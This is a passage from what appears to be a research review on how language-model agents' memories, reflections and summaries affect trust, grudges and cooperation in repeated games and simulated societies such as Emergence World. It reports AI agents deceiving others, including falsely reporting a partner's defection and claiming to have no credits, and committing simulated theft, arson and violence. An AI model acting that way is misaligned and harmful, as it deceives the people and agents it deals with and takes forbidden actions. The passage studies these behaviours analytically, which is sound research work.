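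The risk is greater with partners than in the software example because partners react to how the agent treats them, while software works the same way whatever the agent believes about it. If Ana avoids Ben, it never sees him share, and if it punishes him, he may retaliate and give it new evidence that he is untrustworthy.

Du describes a remedy called reflection grounding, which requires the agent to cite specific events for each reflection. To record that "Ben is unreliable", the agent would have to cite, say, three occasions when he let Ana down. This makes baseless claims less likely and lets a person check them afterwards. But Ana's belief in the example already comes with accurate citations. If Ben kept the takings on 3 of 40 days, the agent can cite three true records and still give a misleading picture. Du acknowledges that the cited events may be unrepresentative. Asking the agent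 to count the days Ben shared, or to give the strongest evidence against the belief, would address this more directly.

Citing evidence also can't help if the note misreports the event. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent running Qwen3-235B received a donation from Jack, then told the group that Jack had defected and advised others not to cooperate with him. Only the two players had seen what happened, so the other agents could check the message only against their own experience of Jack and other messages about him.

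The closest test of the remedy involves household tasks rather than partners. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents that attempt a task in a text simulation of a house, learn only whether they succeeded, and write a reflection before trying again. The agents used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed any reflection, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. One task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, and all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the prompt restated the correct task at every attempt.

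They then tried several changes on the 16 tasks, with up to ten attempts each:

| Memory | Tasks solved | Notes that named the right object |
|---|---|---|
| None, wiped before every attempt | 2 | No notes |
| Reflections that must quote the failed step | 2 | Not reported |
| Reflections based on failed steps that a program extracts | 3 | 86% |
| Ordinary reflections, written by GPT-4o mini | 2 | 100% |

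Requiring the model to quote its evidence worked no better than giving it no memory. When a program extracted the evidence instead, the model solved one more task. Its notes were also much more accurate, although the new prompt restates the task, which makes the object easier to name. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time but still solved only two tasks, so more accurate memory was not enough.

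The harm from the false notes is clear in only two tasks, which the agent solved on the first attempt without memory and after seven or eight attempts with it. Dixit and colleagues treat the other 14 tasks as too hard for the model. But their table lists ten of those 14 as solved within ten attempts in the original runs, which included the false notes. The table's bottom row, however, counts no successes for those runs. If the individual entries are right, the agent did better on these ten tasks with the false notes than with no notes.

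*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) proposes that a third party write the agent's lessons and that the program store a lesson only if all reviewers agree. In its example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. The agent blames the order of its steps and stores the advice to reorder them and try again, so the lesson repeats the original mistake. For beliefs about partners, outside review could catch a judgment that goes beyond the evidence, such as "dishonest" after one broken promise. It would work less well when only one agent saw the event, because the reviewers would depend on that agent's account.

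Du also suggests checking reflections against known facts, lowering confidence in them when no new evidence supports them, deleting unconfirmed ones after a set time, and deliberately challenging them. Ana could challenge its belief by sharing again for two days. Suppose both agents are stuck keeping the takings, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Ana loses 1 point on the first day of sharing and another on the second if Ben doesn't respond. If he does, both return to sharing, and Ana gains 2 points a day from that day on. With 30 days left after the first attempt, the test is worthwhile if the chance that Ben responds is above 2/61, or about 3%. Ana can't tell from a stored belief that Ben is dishonest whether that chance is 1% or 30%, and the decision depends on it.

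### Reflections that preserve cooperation

A general statement can also protect a partner's reputation. If Ana's model had written "Ben shares reliably and has lapsed once", later prompts would contain that sentence instead of a record of the betrayal, and Ana would probably keep sharing. Raw events can obscure a pattern like this, as old defections did when Liu and colleagues lengthened the window.

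Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested profiles that work this way. After an interaction, the model rates its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits, including trustworthiness and reliability, and gives brief evidence for each rating. Its instructions are to look for dominant patterns rather than isolated events. A small model, Qwen3-8B, played 50-round games against programs that cooperated with a fixed probability. The control agents saw the same history and reasoned about it, but wrote no profile.

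The benefit is clearest in the stag hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly, so a cautious player may prefer the safe option. A program that cooperates 85% of the time still defects seven or eight times in 50 rounds. With noisy partners like this, agents scored 0.34 without profiles and 0.80 with them on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they could tell cooperative partners from uncooperative ones. Across all partners, agents with profiles earned 15% less than the best possible play would have, while control agents earned 65% less.

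The profiles also helped in the prisoner's dilemma, where the shortfall fell from 135% to 78%. This may not mean that agents cooperated more. With the usual payoffs, the best reply to a program that ignores the agent's moves is always to defect, so a more accurate view of the partner could lead to more defection. This may not hold for every partner, because the partner's moves could fail in this game, which changed some payoffs.

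The benefit depends on partners staying the same. Abdurahman and colleagues report that a few early updates kept most of the gains, but a partner program with fixed probabilities gives an agent no reason to revise its profile later. They warn that stable profiles could slow adaptation when a partner changes abruptly. When they tested sudden changes, the profiles updated gradually and sometimes helped the agent adapt.

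They also varied which model wrote the profiles and which used them, in a set of more complex tasks. One was Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The table gives the scores for how well the models played it.

| Model that acts | No profiles | GPT-4o mini writes the profiles | Qwen3-8B writes the profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25.3 | 29.5 | 36.5 |
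| Qwen3-8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Switching the model that writes the profiles from GPT-4o mini to Qwen raised the score by 6 or 7 points, while switching the model that acts in the same way raised it by about 20. GPT-4o mini's profiles were generic and mostly positive, whereas Qwen used more of the rating scale and distinguished better between players. An agent with GPT-4o mini's profiles might look trusting simply because GPT-4o mini rates nearly everyone well. These scores measure skill at Werewolf, and no one has yet made the same comparison for cooperation rates in a repeated game.

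## Summaries and the history of a conflict

A summary replaces the events it describes, while a reflection is stored alongside them. Suppose Ben keeps the takings on day 12 while Ana shares. On day 13 Ana keeps the takings in reply and Ben shares. Ben apologises, and from day 14 both share again. The model's first summary might read "Ben kept the takings on day 12, Ana did the same on day 13 in reply, and both have shared since Ben apologised." The next might read "Both have kept the takings at times, but they now share", and the one after that "There has been trouble with Ben over money." All three are true, but the second no longer shows who started the quarrel, and the third leaves out how often it happened and that it ended.

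Strategies depend on these details. Agent B, whose threshold is half, needs the count, and an all-or-none player needs to know whether both players made the same move in the same round. In the two-round tests, Claude Sonnet 4 treated its own defections differently when its partner had provoked them. It couldn't tell from the summary "both have kept the takings at times" whether it had been provoked.

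A peaceful history is easy to summarize, because "both shared every day from 1 to 100" leaves nothing out. A conflict is irregular, so it takes more words to describe. *You don't need long context* (2026) makes a similar point about coin tosses, where an agent that must look up the result of a particular toss will eventually fail if a model keeps condensing the record. The paper's solution, like MemGPT's, is to keep a full log that the agent can consult.

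The timing of a summary also limits what it can preserve. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model writes each summary before it knows what the agent will need later. When the model condenses day 12, for example, it can't know that on day 40 Ana will need to compare a new lapse by Ben with the first one. Coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI also use rolling summaries.

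### A worked example of biased summarising

This is an illustration with invented rates. Ben's history with Ana contains 90 cooperative acts and 10 betrayals. Each time the model rewrites the record, it keeps half of the cooperative acts, which are all alike, and nine tenths of the betrayals, which are striking.

If each summary keeps 50% of Ben's cooperative acts and 90% of his betrayals, then after three passes, 90 cooperative acts shrink to about 11.3 (90 × 0.5³) and 10 betrayals to about 7.3 (10 × 0.9³). Betrayals then make up about 39% of the record, although Ben betrayed Ana 10% of the time.

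The last column reverses the bias, so that each pass keeps nine tenths of the cooperative acts and half of the betrayals. It also assumes a worse partner, with 40 betrayals in 100 acts. The table gives betrayals as a percentage of the remaining acts.

| Passes | 10 betrayals, model favours betrayals | 10 betrayals, model favours cooperation | 40 betrayals, model favours cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
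| 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 17 | 6 | 27 |
| 2 | 26 | 3 | 17 |
| 3 | 39 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 54 | 1 | 6 |

With the first bias, agent B would stop cooperating with a mostly reliable partner after the fourth pass. With the second, a partner that exploits Ana on 40 days in 100 appears, after three passes, to have done so on only 10. If Ana always shares, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ana earns 1.8 points a day from this partner, but would earn 2.7 if the record were accurate.

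The error in a repeatedly summarized history depends on how much more often the model keeps betrayals than cooperative acts. If it keeps 90% of betrayals and 50% of cooperative acts, each pass multiplies the ratio of betrayals to cooperative acts by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With a milder bias, where it keeps 90% of betrayals and 80% of cooperative acts, the share of betrayals still rises from 10% to about 27% after ten passes.

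In a running game, new events dilute the old ones. Suppose the model updates the summary after every 100 acts, and Ben still betrays Ana in 10 of them. With the first bias, the share of betrayals in the summary rises more slowly, to about 39% after ten updates, but it eventually settles at 50%. An agent that relied on this summary would come to believe that its partner betrays it half the time, even though the actual rate has stayed at 10%.

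A real summary is a few sentences rather than a list of acts, so a model could avoid this error by writing "shared 90 times, kept the takings 10 times". These totals would still leave out the order of events.

### What survives a chain of retellings

No study has yet measured how repeated summarising changes a record of conflicts between agents. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compares six ways for agents to forget, including summarising, and scores them on measures that include social recall but not recall of who wronged whom. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of text.

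Agreements seem to be easily lost in summaries. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project constraints, such as a client's veto on a piece of software, in an 88-turn conversation. After one round of summarising, 91% of the constraints were still correct. After three rounds, 46% were correct and 53% were gone. The loss sped up, since keeping 91% in each round would have left about 75% after three. The model used its defaults in place of the missing constraints and gave no sign of uncertainty. If a summary dropped a truce between two agents in the same way, an agent's next move would depend on how the model treats a partner with whom it has no truce.

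*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models translate a news text back and forth between languages, and the content became gradually more distorted. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested relaying without translation. They gave Gemini 3 Flash an invented 195-word news report containing 26 marked facts and instructed it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They then passed each answer to a fresh copy of the model, 100 times in a row. Across 100 such chains, an average of about nine facts survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps.

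The table shows which facts survived. The last column is an analogy with Ana's record of Ben, which the experiment didn't test.

| Kind of detail | Survival after 100 steps | What it might carry in a record of a quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Place names | 100% | Where it happened |
| Sums of money and quantities | Over 50% | How much Ben kept |
| People's names | 25–50% | Who kept it |
| Dates | 35% | The order of events |
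| Vote counts | 30% | A tally of sharing and keeping |
| Percentages | Under 25% | How often Ben shares |
| Quotes and hedged statements | Under 25% | The promise, the apology, doubts about motives |

These rates are rough because all the chains started from one article, which had only one place name and four dates. They still fit the concern about quarrels, since details about order and frequency were preserved less well than the setting.

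Points of view also tended to disappear. A second text presented three perspectives on data privacy, each as a view that some people hold, and on average fewer than one survived. When a text combined four arguments about a local dispute, the more persuasive ones survived better. An environmental argument for new apartment buildings kept 34% of its key ideas when the model relayed it alone, but 14% when the text also contained three other arguments. Ben's weak excuse might disappear in the same way beside Ana's strong complaint.

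The evidence only partly supports the assumption that striking events survive. One text was an angry post about leaving a job, framed as a betrayal. After 100 steps, a model acting as judge still classed it as mainly angry in 94% of chains. But a post expressing disgust and moral condemnation kept its main emotion in only 4% of chains, and most often became hopeful. In a separate test with excited posts, the most intense ones lost the most intensity. So a summary could record that Ana was angry but leave out why Ben's act was wrong.

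When Ghafouri and Ferrara added a final step that asked the model to write for a human reader, the share of angry posts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%. An agent's memory could therefore become milder just because its designer asked for notes that a person could read. The relays also differ from a working memory because nothing new happens between steps and the model doesn't need the text for a later decision.

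### Who gets the blame

A summary can shift blame without containing a false statement. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) examined how models retell real events from news articles. The distortions it found tended to make the perpetrator seem less responsible. Models left out the person responsible without justification six times as often in stories as in summaries. Checks on grammar and on individual claims missed the problem. "The conversation turned violent" is an active sentence and may be true, but it has no attacker. The higher rate in stories suggests that diaries, which the agents in Emergence World keep, may be riskier than plain summaries as records of a quarrel.

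Rewording can also change a model's verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models judged personal conflicts before and after changes to the accounts. The changes tended to spread blame among the people involved. When different models converged on a verdict, they most often blamed everyone (41%) or the other person (38%). They blamed the narrator in only 9% of these cases, though narrators may have been in the right more often.

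Details unrelated to the event can also affect a model's verdict. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) gave models a dispute over an incident between a dog and a cat. GPT blamed the dog's owner in 177 runs, but in only 146 when told that the owner was a prosecutor and another party was a police officer. A summary could therefore change the verdict both by keeping a partner's job and by dropping the order of events.

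An agent that writes its own record might also favour itself, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs divided the credit after a harvest and the blame after a capture. Models in the safer position claimed 0.434 of the credit and accepted 0.430 of the blame, while humans in that position claimed 0.469 and accepted 0.300. The models chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials. An even split isn't always accurate, because it blames both parties for a one-sided betrayal.

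These four studies suggest that summaries are more likely to blur who was to blame than to exaggerate grudges. If the same is true when agents summarise their own quarrels, forgetting a pattern of exploitation, the second error in the worked example, may be as great a risk as the first.

### Rewriting notes or keeping the events

Repeatedly rewriting a memory can make it useless, even when every event in it was useful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* by giving GPT-5.4 visual puzzles and having it condense what it learned about solving them into notes after each one. The table gives its accuracy after 400 steps under different rules for updating the notes.

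| Rule for updating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model rewrites old notes in place | 43.2% |
| Model only adds notes, and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| Model adds and deletes notes, but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Model only adds notes, and can't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| Program keeps the raw record, with no notes | 76.6% |

The first rule is closest to a rolling summary. The fourth would correspond to a model that writes a note on Ben's conduct each day without seeing its earlier verdicts on him, so that an early mistake can't affect later notes. Even the fourth rule did worse than keeping the raw record, because the first condensing step had already lost information.

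In another test, GPT-5.4 built notes from 19 puzzles that it had solved without any memory. When it condensed all 19 in one pass, it still solved them all. When it updated the notes after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round, even though it had the correct solutions at every step.

The accuracy of stronger models also declined. Claude Sonnet 5, which could inspect, revise and delete its notes, scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58% with it, then fell to 48%. GPT-5.5 peaked at 80% and fell to 68%, below the 78% it scored without memory. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so length wasn't the cause.

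Zhang and colleagues found that condensing notes often removed the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a record of a partner, "keep the takings until Ben apologises" might become "keep the takings". The comparison between puzzles and partners is limited, though, because only a partner can react when an agent acts on a bad note.

### Hunters that rewrite their whole memory

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated prehistoric hunter-gatherers that rewrite their long-term memory at every step. Each prompt contains the last 15 steps of activity and the memory the agent wrote in the previous step. Anything older survives only if the agent copies it into the new version. The prompt includes the warning "once you discard you won't get it back". The program then calls the model again to check the memory for errors and omissions, and keeps only the corrected version.

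The memory has fixed fields for two kinds of conflict. For each hunt, the agent records who struck the animal, who received the food, whether the recipient shared it and whether the division was fair. By default, all the food goes to whoever lands the last blow, so disputes are likely. The agent also chooses the dispute's current stage from a list that includes waiting for a share, warning, retaliating, having finished retaliating and giving up. The prompt includes an instruction to start planning retaliation if three steps pass without a share.

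For each of the other agents, the memory lists fights, robberies and gifts of food in both directions, with a reason for each. It also records the agent's view of the relationship, any agreement between the two, and a plan, which can be to retaliate. These fields keep some of the information that ordinary summaries lose. The reasons can show that an act was provoked, and a stage such as "finished retaliation" can show that a feud is over. But the list of past acts excludes messages, so a promise or an apology is kept only if the agent mentions it somewhere else.

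The template also makes it hard to attribute retaliation to the model, because an agent that must fill in a retaliation plan may retaliate more than one without a template. The prompts also assign each agent one of four moral types. Universal agents care about everyone and must never rob or fight, reciprocal agents help those who help back, kin-focused agents help only relatives, and selfish agents help nobody.

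Zhou and colleagues varied the food supply, the number of discussion rounds before each hunt, and whether agents could see each other's moral types, but kept the memory design fixed. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
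| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round for talking, not two | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

They conclude that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, because nobody can mistake them for a threat. The runs with hidden types fit this conclusion, but in the runs with less time to talk, reciprocal agents survived more often. Four runs per setting are too few to settle the question. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative partners for selfish ones. The cause could be the model's judgment or what it had dropped from its memory, and an experiment with only one memory design can't separate the two.

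One test removed the memory, but it measured only how well agents played their assigned types. GPT-5 inferred an agent's type from its behaviour with 0.89 accuracy under the full design and 0.78 without memory. The test doesn't show whether agents without memory cooperated more or held fewer grudges. Three models also gave similar baseline results, with kin-focused agents surviving most often, but all three had the same memory template and moral instructions.

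### Remembered defeats in *Artificial Leviathan*

An older simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), did vary the amount of memory. Its nine GPT-3.5 agents farm, trade and rob one another for food and land. A robbed agent can resist or concede. If it concedes, it permanently becomes the robber's subordinate, and the robber is supposed to protect it in return. Once every agent answers to a single ruler, Dai and colleagues call the society a commonwealth, after Thomas Hobbes's theory of the state.

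A model writes a short note about each event, and the program gives it to the agents involved, who don't rewrite it. Each agent sees its latest 30 notes, though the researchers also tried 20, 10 and 1. Agents with longer memories tended to form a commonwealth sooner, with a correlation of −0.38 between memory depth and the number of days it took. At a depth of 1, the researchers describe agents that kept repeating aggressive acts without forming a commonwealth.

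The correlation covers 83 of the study's 85 runs, so it seems to include runs that changed settings other than memory depth. Each altered depth had about three runs, so the correlation must depend on a small number of short-memory runs.

The prompt also explains much of the effect. It instructs an agent not to concede if it has never lost to the robber, and to treat conceding as sensible only after many losses to that robber. An agent that can see only one event can't see many losses, so it will resist if it follows the instruction. Longer memory here leads to peace because agents submit to the robber, not because they forgive it.

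In a related test, the program erased an agent's memory whenever it became a subordinate or a superior. A commonwealth then took 36 days to form instead of 21, although robbery became less common. The researchers also varied the number of agents, their aggressiveness and greed, how much their strength varied, and the randomness of the model's answers. They kept the model and its way of writing notes fixed, and no later call condensed those notes. Their results therefore concern how many defeats an agent can remember, but not what happens when a model repeatedly summarises them.

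## Model comparisons in a 15-day agent society

The simulations of hunters and farmers mostly kept the model fixed and changed the conditions around it. For Emergence World, the company Emergence AI instead built one simulated town and ran it with different models, keeping the rules, starting conditions and memory software the same. Each run lasted up to 15 days, long enough for agents to build up large records of their neighbours. If long simulations can reveal a model's disposition, this one should, and most press reports were written as if it had.

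### One town, five populations

Ten agents live in a town of more than 40 places, with New York's time and weather. Their names and roles are the same in every world. For example, Kade is a risk researcher, Anchor is a conflict mediator and Flora is a resource strategist. They act only by calling tools. Most of the 120 or so tools are for ordinary actions such as walking, talking, voting and writing blog posts, but agents can also punch others, steal from them or set fire to buildings.

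An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with 3 credits and earns more by presenting its recent work to the others, who vote on which agent deserves a grant. Agents can also ask for credits or steal up to 10 at a time. Proposals that win 70% of the vote change the town's rules and can remove an agent.

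The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the prompts also encourage conflict. They list punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, then add that physical violence is criminal. Anchor's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontation. A model that follows its role closely may therefore commit more crimes than one that follows it loosely, regardless of how it would behave without the role.

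In each of four worlds, a different model ran all ten agents. The fifth world mixed all four models. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found consistent overall outcomes, but they report figures from only one run of each. They count successful punches, thefts and arsons as crimes.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Public posts | Articles added to the constitution |
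|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 249 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 281 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 360 | 15 |

Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The company's announcement reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Flora set 28 fires according to that breakdown but 56 according to a case study in the same paper. The Grok agents supposedly all died within four days, but a day-by-day table shows them active on six dates. These discrepancies don't change how the worlds rank, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

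### What the researchers and the press concluded

Akkil and colleagues take the disposition view when they define the crime count, writing that a high count under identical rules shows a tendency to coerce that is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". In the limitations section, however, they ask readers to treat their findings as illustrations "rather than as causal claims about the underlying models", and they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. The company's announcement contains a similar disclaimer. The experiment can support only this more cautious reading.

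Most of the coverage focused on differences between the models. The headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026), in Fortune, ranked them. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* sorted them from good to bad, although it also noted that Emergence AI sells the kind of safety system it recommends. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), treated the run as evidence of risk from Grok. In September, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported the researchers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had time to develop distinct personalities. In late November, Yetman's *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (2026) still contrasted models that built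 stable homes with models that burned everything down.

Even among these runs, which one was safest depends on what you count. The Claude agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the town's financial records and found 18 cases in the Claude world in which an agent with credits to spend told others that it had none and was about to shut down. The Grok world had 4 such cases but lasted only about four days, so both worlds had roughly one a day. The 18 cases also come from only a handful of episodes, because a lie repeated to five neighbours counted as five cases.

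The models were also the cheaper versions from each company, and newer ones have replaced them. Emergence AI has announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4.

The consistency between runs makes it unlikely that Grok's collapse was a fluke. Repeated runs matter because ten agents who react to each other all day are closer to one observation than to ten. But the consistency doesn't help separate the effect of memory from that of the model's disposition, because a model that tends to write resentful notes and then act on them will do so in every run.

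### Grok among other models

The mixed world casts doubt on the claim that the environment wasn't responsible. The table gives violations as a percentage of each model's actions.

| Model | In its own world | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The three Grok agents in the mixed world took 2,277 actions. At a violation rate of 4.6%, they would have committed about 105 violations, but they committed 10, and a single agent, Blackbox, committed 9 of those. Akkil and colleagues call this normative suppression, meaning that the law-abiding majority around the Grok agents restrained them. In a world where every agent runs on Grok, changing the model changes both an agent and everyone it deals with.

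Roles could also explain some of the drop. The published excerpt from the start of the Grok world shows a fight between Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed world, Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, so the Grok agents no longer had two of those roles. Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model and not the role, because Kade broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions on Grok and 0.07% on Claude. This shows that the model matters, but it doesn't rule out an effect of role. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world had violation rates of 0.6% (Anchor), 3.1% (Mira) and 7.8% (Flora), a thirteenfold range within one model. A fairer test would compare Blackbox, Genome and Anvil, the three agents that ran on Grok in both worlds.

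The model list gives "grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning" for Grok's own world and "grok-4-1-fast" for the mixed one. The mixed list also shortens the Claude and Gemini names, so "grok-4-1-fast" is probably an abbreviation and not a different model.

The drop was there from the start, so accumulated memories are unlikely to be its main cause. As a separate measure, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every logged action as a violation or not. The labels are crude, since they include failed attempts and even an agent's notes about its own crimes, but they give a count for each date. By the end of the third date, the Grok world had 244 violations, so three average Grok agents would have accounted for about 73, while the whole mixed world had 30. Different neighbours, different roles or both must have mattered before the agents had many memories.

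### Who writes an agent's past

Every world has the same event log, diaries and relationship records, but much of the text in them comes from the agents. The program builds a new prompt for every turn, and the published template shows what goes into it:

| Part of the prompt | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Energy and other needs, credits, location, who is nearby | The program |
| Recent conversations, word for word | The program |
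| Relationships, each with a type, a level of trust, a tone and a reason | The agent's model, apart from a count of interactions |
| Stored memories | The agent's model, through a tool for adding them |
| Summaries of past experiences and conversations | A model |
| "Soul", a list of core beliefs that override everything else | The agent's model |

The diary isn't in the prompt unless the agent looks it up. In the main text, Akkil and colleagues describe the event log as automatic, and agents can search it. But the template also includes a tool for adding "genuine new facts" to long-term memory, and the tool list has another for deleting them. So what an agent reads about last week without searching is mostly what its own model saved and didn't delete.

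*What AI Agents Forget*, a blog post from a firm that sells AI systems to businesses, describes the summaries in more detail, apparently drawing on the project's documentation. When an agent's memories reach 100,000 tokens, the model condenses them in batches of 500 until they take up about 50,000, and the originals go into an archive. The post links this to self-care, which agents in the town go home to do, so an agent's habits may also affect when its memories are condensed. Soul entries are never summarised. One example in the post, "I believe conflict is the engine of progress", sounds a lot like Anchor's role description. An agent that adopted this belief on day 2 would still be reading it on every turn on day 15, unless it deleted the entry.

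The relationship records are the closest thing in the town to the trust scores and partner profiles discussed earlier, and the models used them very differently. Ten agents can label 90 relationships, since A's view of B and B's view of A count separately. The Gemini agents labelled 43 of the 90 over the run and used 9 of the 20 available types, such as rival or best friend. The Claude agents labelled about 32 but used only 5 types. The GPT-5-mini agents labelled 1, so for almost all of them, the part of the prompt about relationships can't have contained any label they had chosen. Some of the difference in these memories comes from what happened in each world, as agents that die within a week have less time to make friends or enemies.

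Models given the same task also differ in how much they write down. In the AI Village, an AI Digest project in which agents share a daily goal, the goal one day was for the agents to improve their own memory. According to a machine-written summary of that day, Claude Opus 4.5 cut its notes from about 7,000 words to 500, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its notes from 18,000 to 823. This is an anecdote about two closely related models, but the agents in Emergence World were constantly making the same kind of choice about how much to keep.

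The models also had context windows of different sizes, because Akkil and colleagues left each at its vendor's default. If the limit of 100,000 tokens applies, this probably made little difference.

### Acting on notes and writing them

Suppose the researchers had given the Grok agents notes about the same events written by Claude, and the Grok agents had then broken the rules in x% of their actions. The gap between the two models' worlds, 4.6% against 0%, would split into two parts:

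4.6 − 0 = (x − 0) + (4.6 − x)

The first part is the difference in how the two models act on the same notes. The second is what Grok's own notes add. If x were 4, nearly all of the gap would come from how Grok acts, and another memory design would hardly change it. If x were 0.5, nearly all of it would come from what Grok writes. The published rates would be the same in both cases, because x cancels out. (The sum also ignores the neighbours, who change along with the agent.)

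Akkil and colleagues report no run in which they removed or changed a memory system, so the effect of memory on cooperation in their experiment is unknown. If the second season again varies only the models, that effect will remain unknown.

The clearest sign that records affected conduct comes from Kade, a Claude agent that committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. In the mixed world, Flora began setting fire to buildings on day 4. On day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. The threat and the two thefts were the only violations by Claude agents in the mixed world, although IFLScience wrote that Claude had committed "a few violent crimes" there.

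In its threat, Kade said that Flora had burned 27 buildings. Kade had waited through six days of fires, and no single event visible to it on day 10 would have contained that number, so the number must have come from a record or from Kade's own counting. If the prompt had shown only the last day or two, Kade would have known about the latest fire, but perhaps not that it was one of 27. We can't know whether Kade would still have hit back. It might have done so after any second fire at its home. Without the notes, it might also have hit back sooner, if they included reasons for patience.

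Diaries also may not explain why agents act as they do. In one run, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company's announcement presents this as a milestone. But the same model cast the vote and wrote the diary, and the entry may have been a reason for the vote, a justification of it or just the kind of thing a diary in a story would contain.

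### Is choosing what to remember part of a disposition?

Someone who holds the disposition view can accept all of this. The model chooses what to write down, so filling its notes with grievances reflects its character as much as attacking others does, just as nursing grudges reflects a person's character. And for a company that plans to run agents on this exact software, the model's total effect is what matters, however it comes about.

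This is a good reply, and it saves the claim that the difference between the worlds came from the models. But it gives up the prediction that the same models would differ in the same way with another kind of memory, which is what most people want when they ask which model is more peaceful. A disposition has to hold across settings, and a tendency that works through diaries and relationship labels depends on the agent having them. In a repeated game with a plain log of moves, the model has nowhere to write down a grievance.

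The designers also influence what the models write. The template sorts an agent's relationships under headings that include "Complicated" and "Tensions", and it asks for a reason with each label. A model given a blank page might not have classified its neighbours. Part of the result therefore comes from the form the agents fill in, as with the hunter-gatherers' retaliation plans, though less strongly. Agents in the town can also pass memories to each other directly through a tool. In the mixed world, a Claude agent could therefore be acting on a note that Gemini wrote, and it would be odd to call that note part of Claude's disposition.

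### What another memory design might change

The first day of each run is the best evidence for the disposition view, because the agents started with no memories and neutral relationships. On the first date, the crude count has 51 violations in the Grok world, 14 in the Gemini world and none in the Claude world. In one early exchange, Blackbox punched Anchor at 18:25 and Anchor hit back within the same minute. Retaliating like this takes only the last few lines of the conversation, which almost any memory design would show the model. Violence in the Grok world was already near its peak on the second date and stayed there until the population was dying out. A different memory might have prolonged or shortened the feuds, but it probably wouldn't have made the Grok world peaceful.

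Claude's record in its own world would probably be similar with a different memory setup too, because nobody committed a crime there and a better or worse memory of a peaceful past makes little difference. The mixed world is a harder test because the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, lived among arsonists and thieves. They still committed only 3 violations in 8,168 actions, all of them by Kade. This is strong evidence for the disposition view, with one small exception: Kade's retaliation, the only event that might depend on memory.

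Memory had the most time to affect behaviour in Gemini's world. By a crude count that includes notes about crimes, violations there averaged 37 a day over the first eight dates and 80 a day over the last nine. Some of the rise may be agents writing about violence more often. But the rate more than doubled while the roles, rules and model stayed the same, which suggests that something accumulated. Records of old offences are an obvious candidate, as are burned buildings, lost credits and the neighbours' habits. Gemini's rate could be quite different in a town where agents see only the last day.

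Agents that falsely claimed to have no credits were not misremembering, because the prompt includes the agent's current balance on every turn. Memory matters more for their neighbours, who could refuse the next plea if they remembered a false one. Lies might become less common if they stopped working.

Starvation in the GPT-5-mini world would be the hardest result to change by redesigning the memory. The agents cast no votes, committed two crimes and died within a week because they did too little to stay alive. Every turn, the program showed each agent its energy level, a warning that it would die at zero and, when the level was critical, an extra emergency notice. Even an agent with no memory would have seen these. Memory could have helped a little with earning credits, because a grant pitch needs a link to finished work, but the agents began with some credits and could recharge at home.

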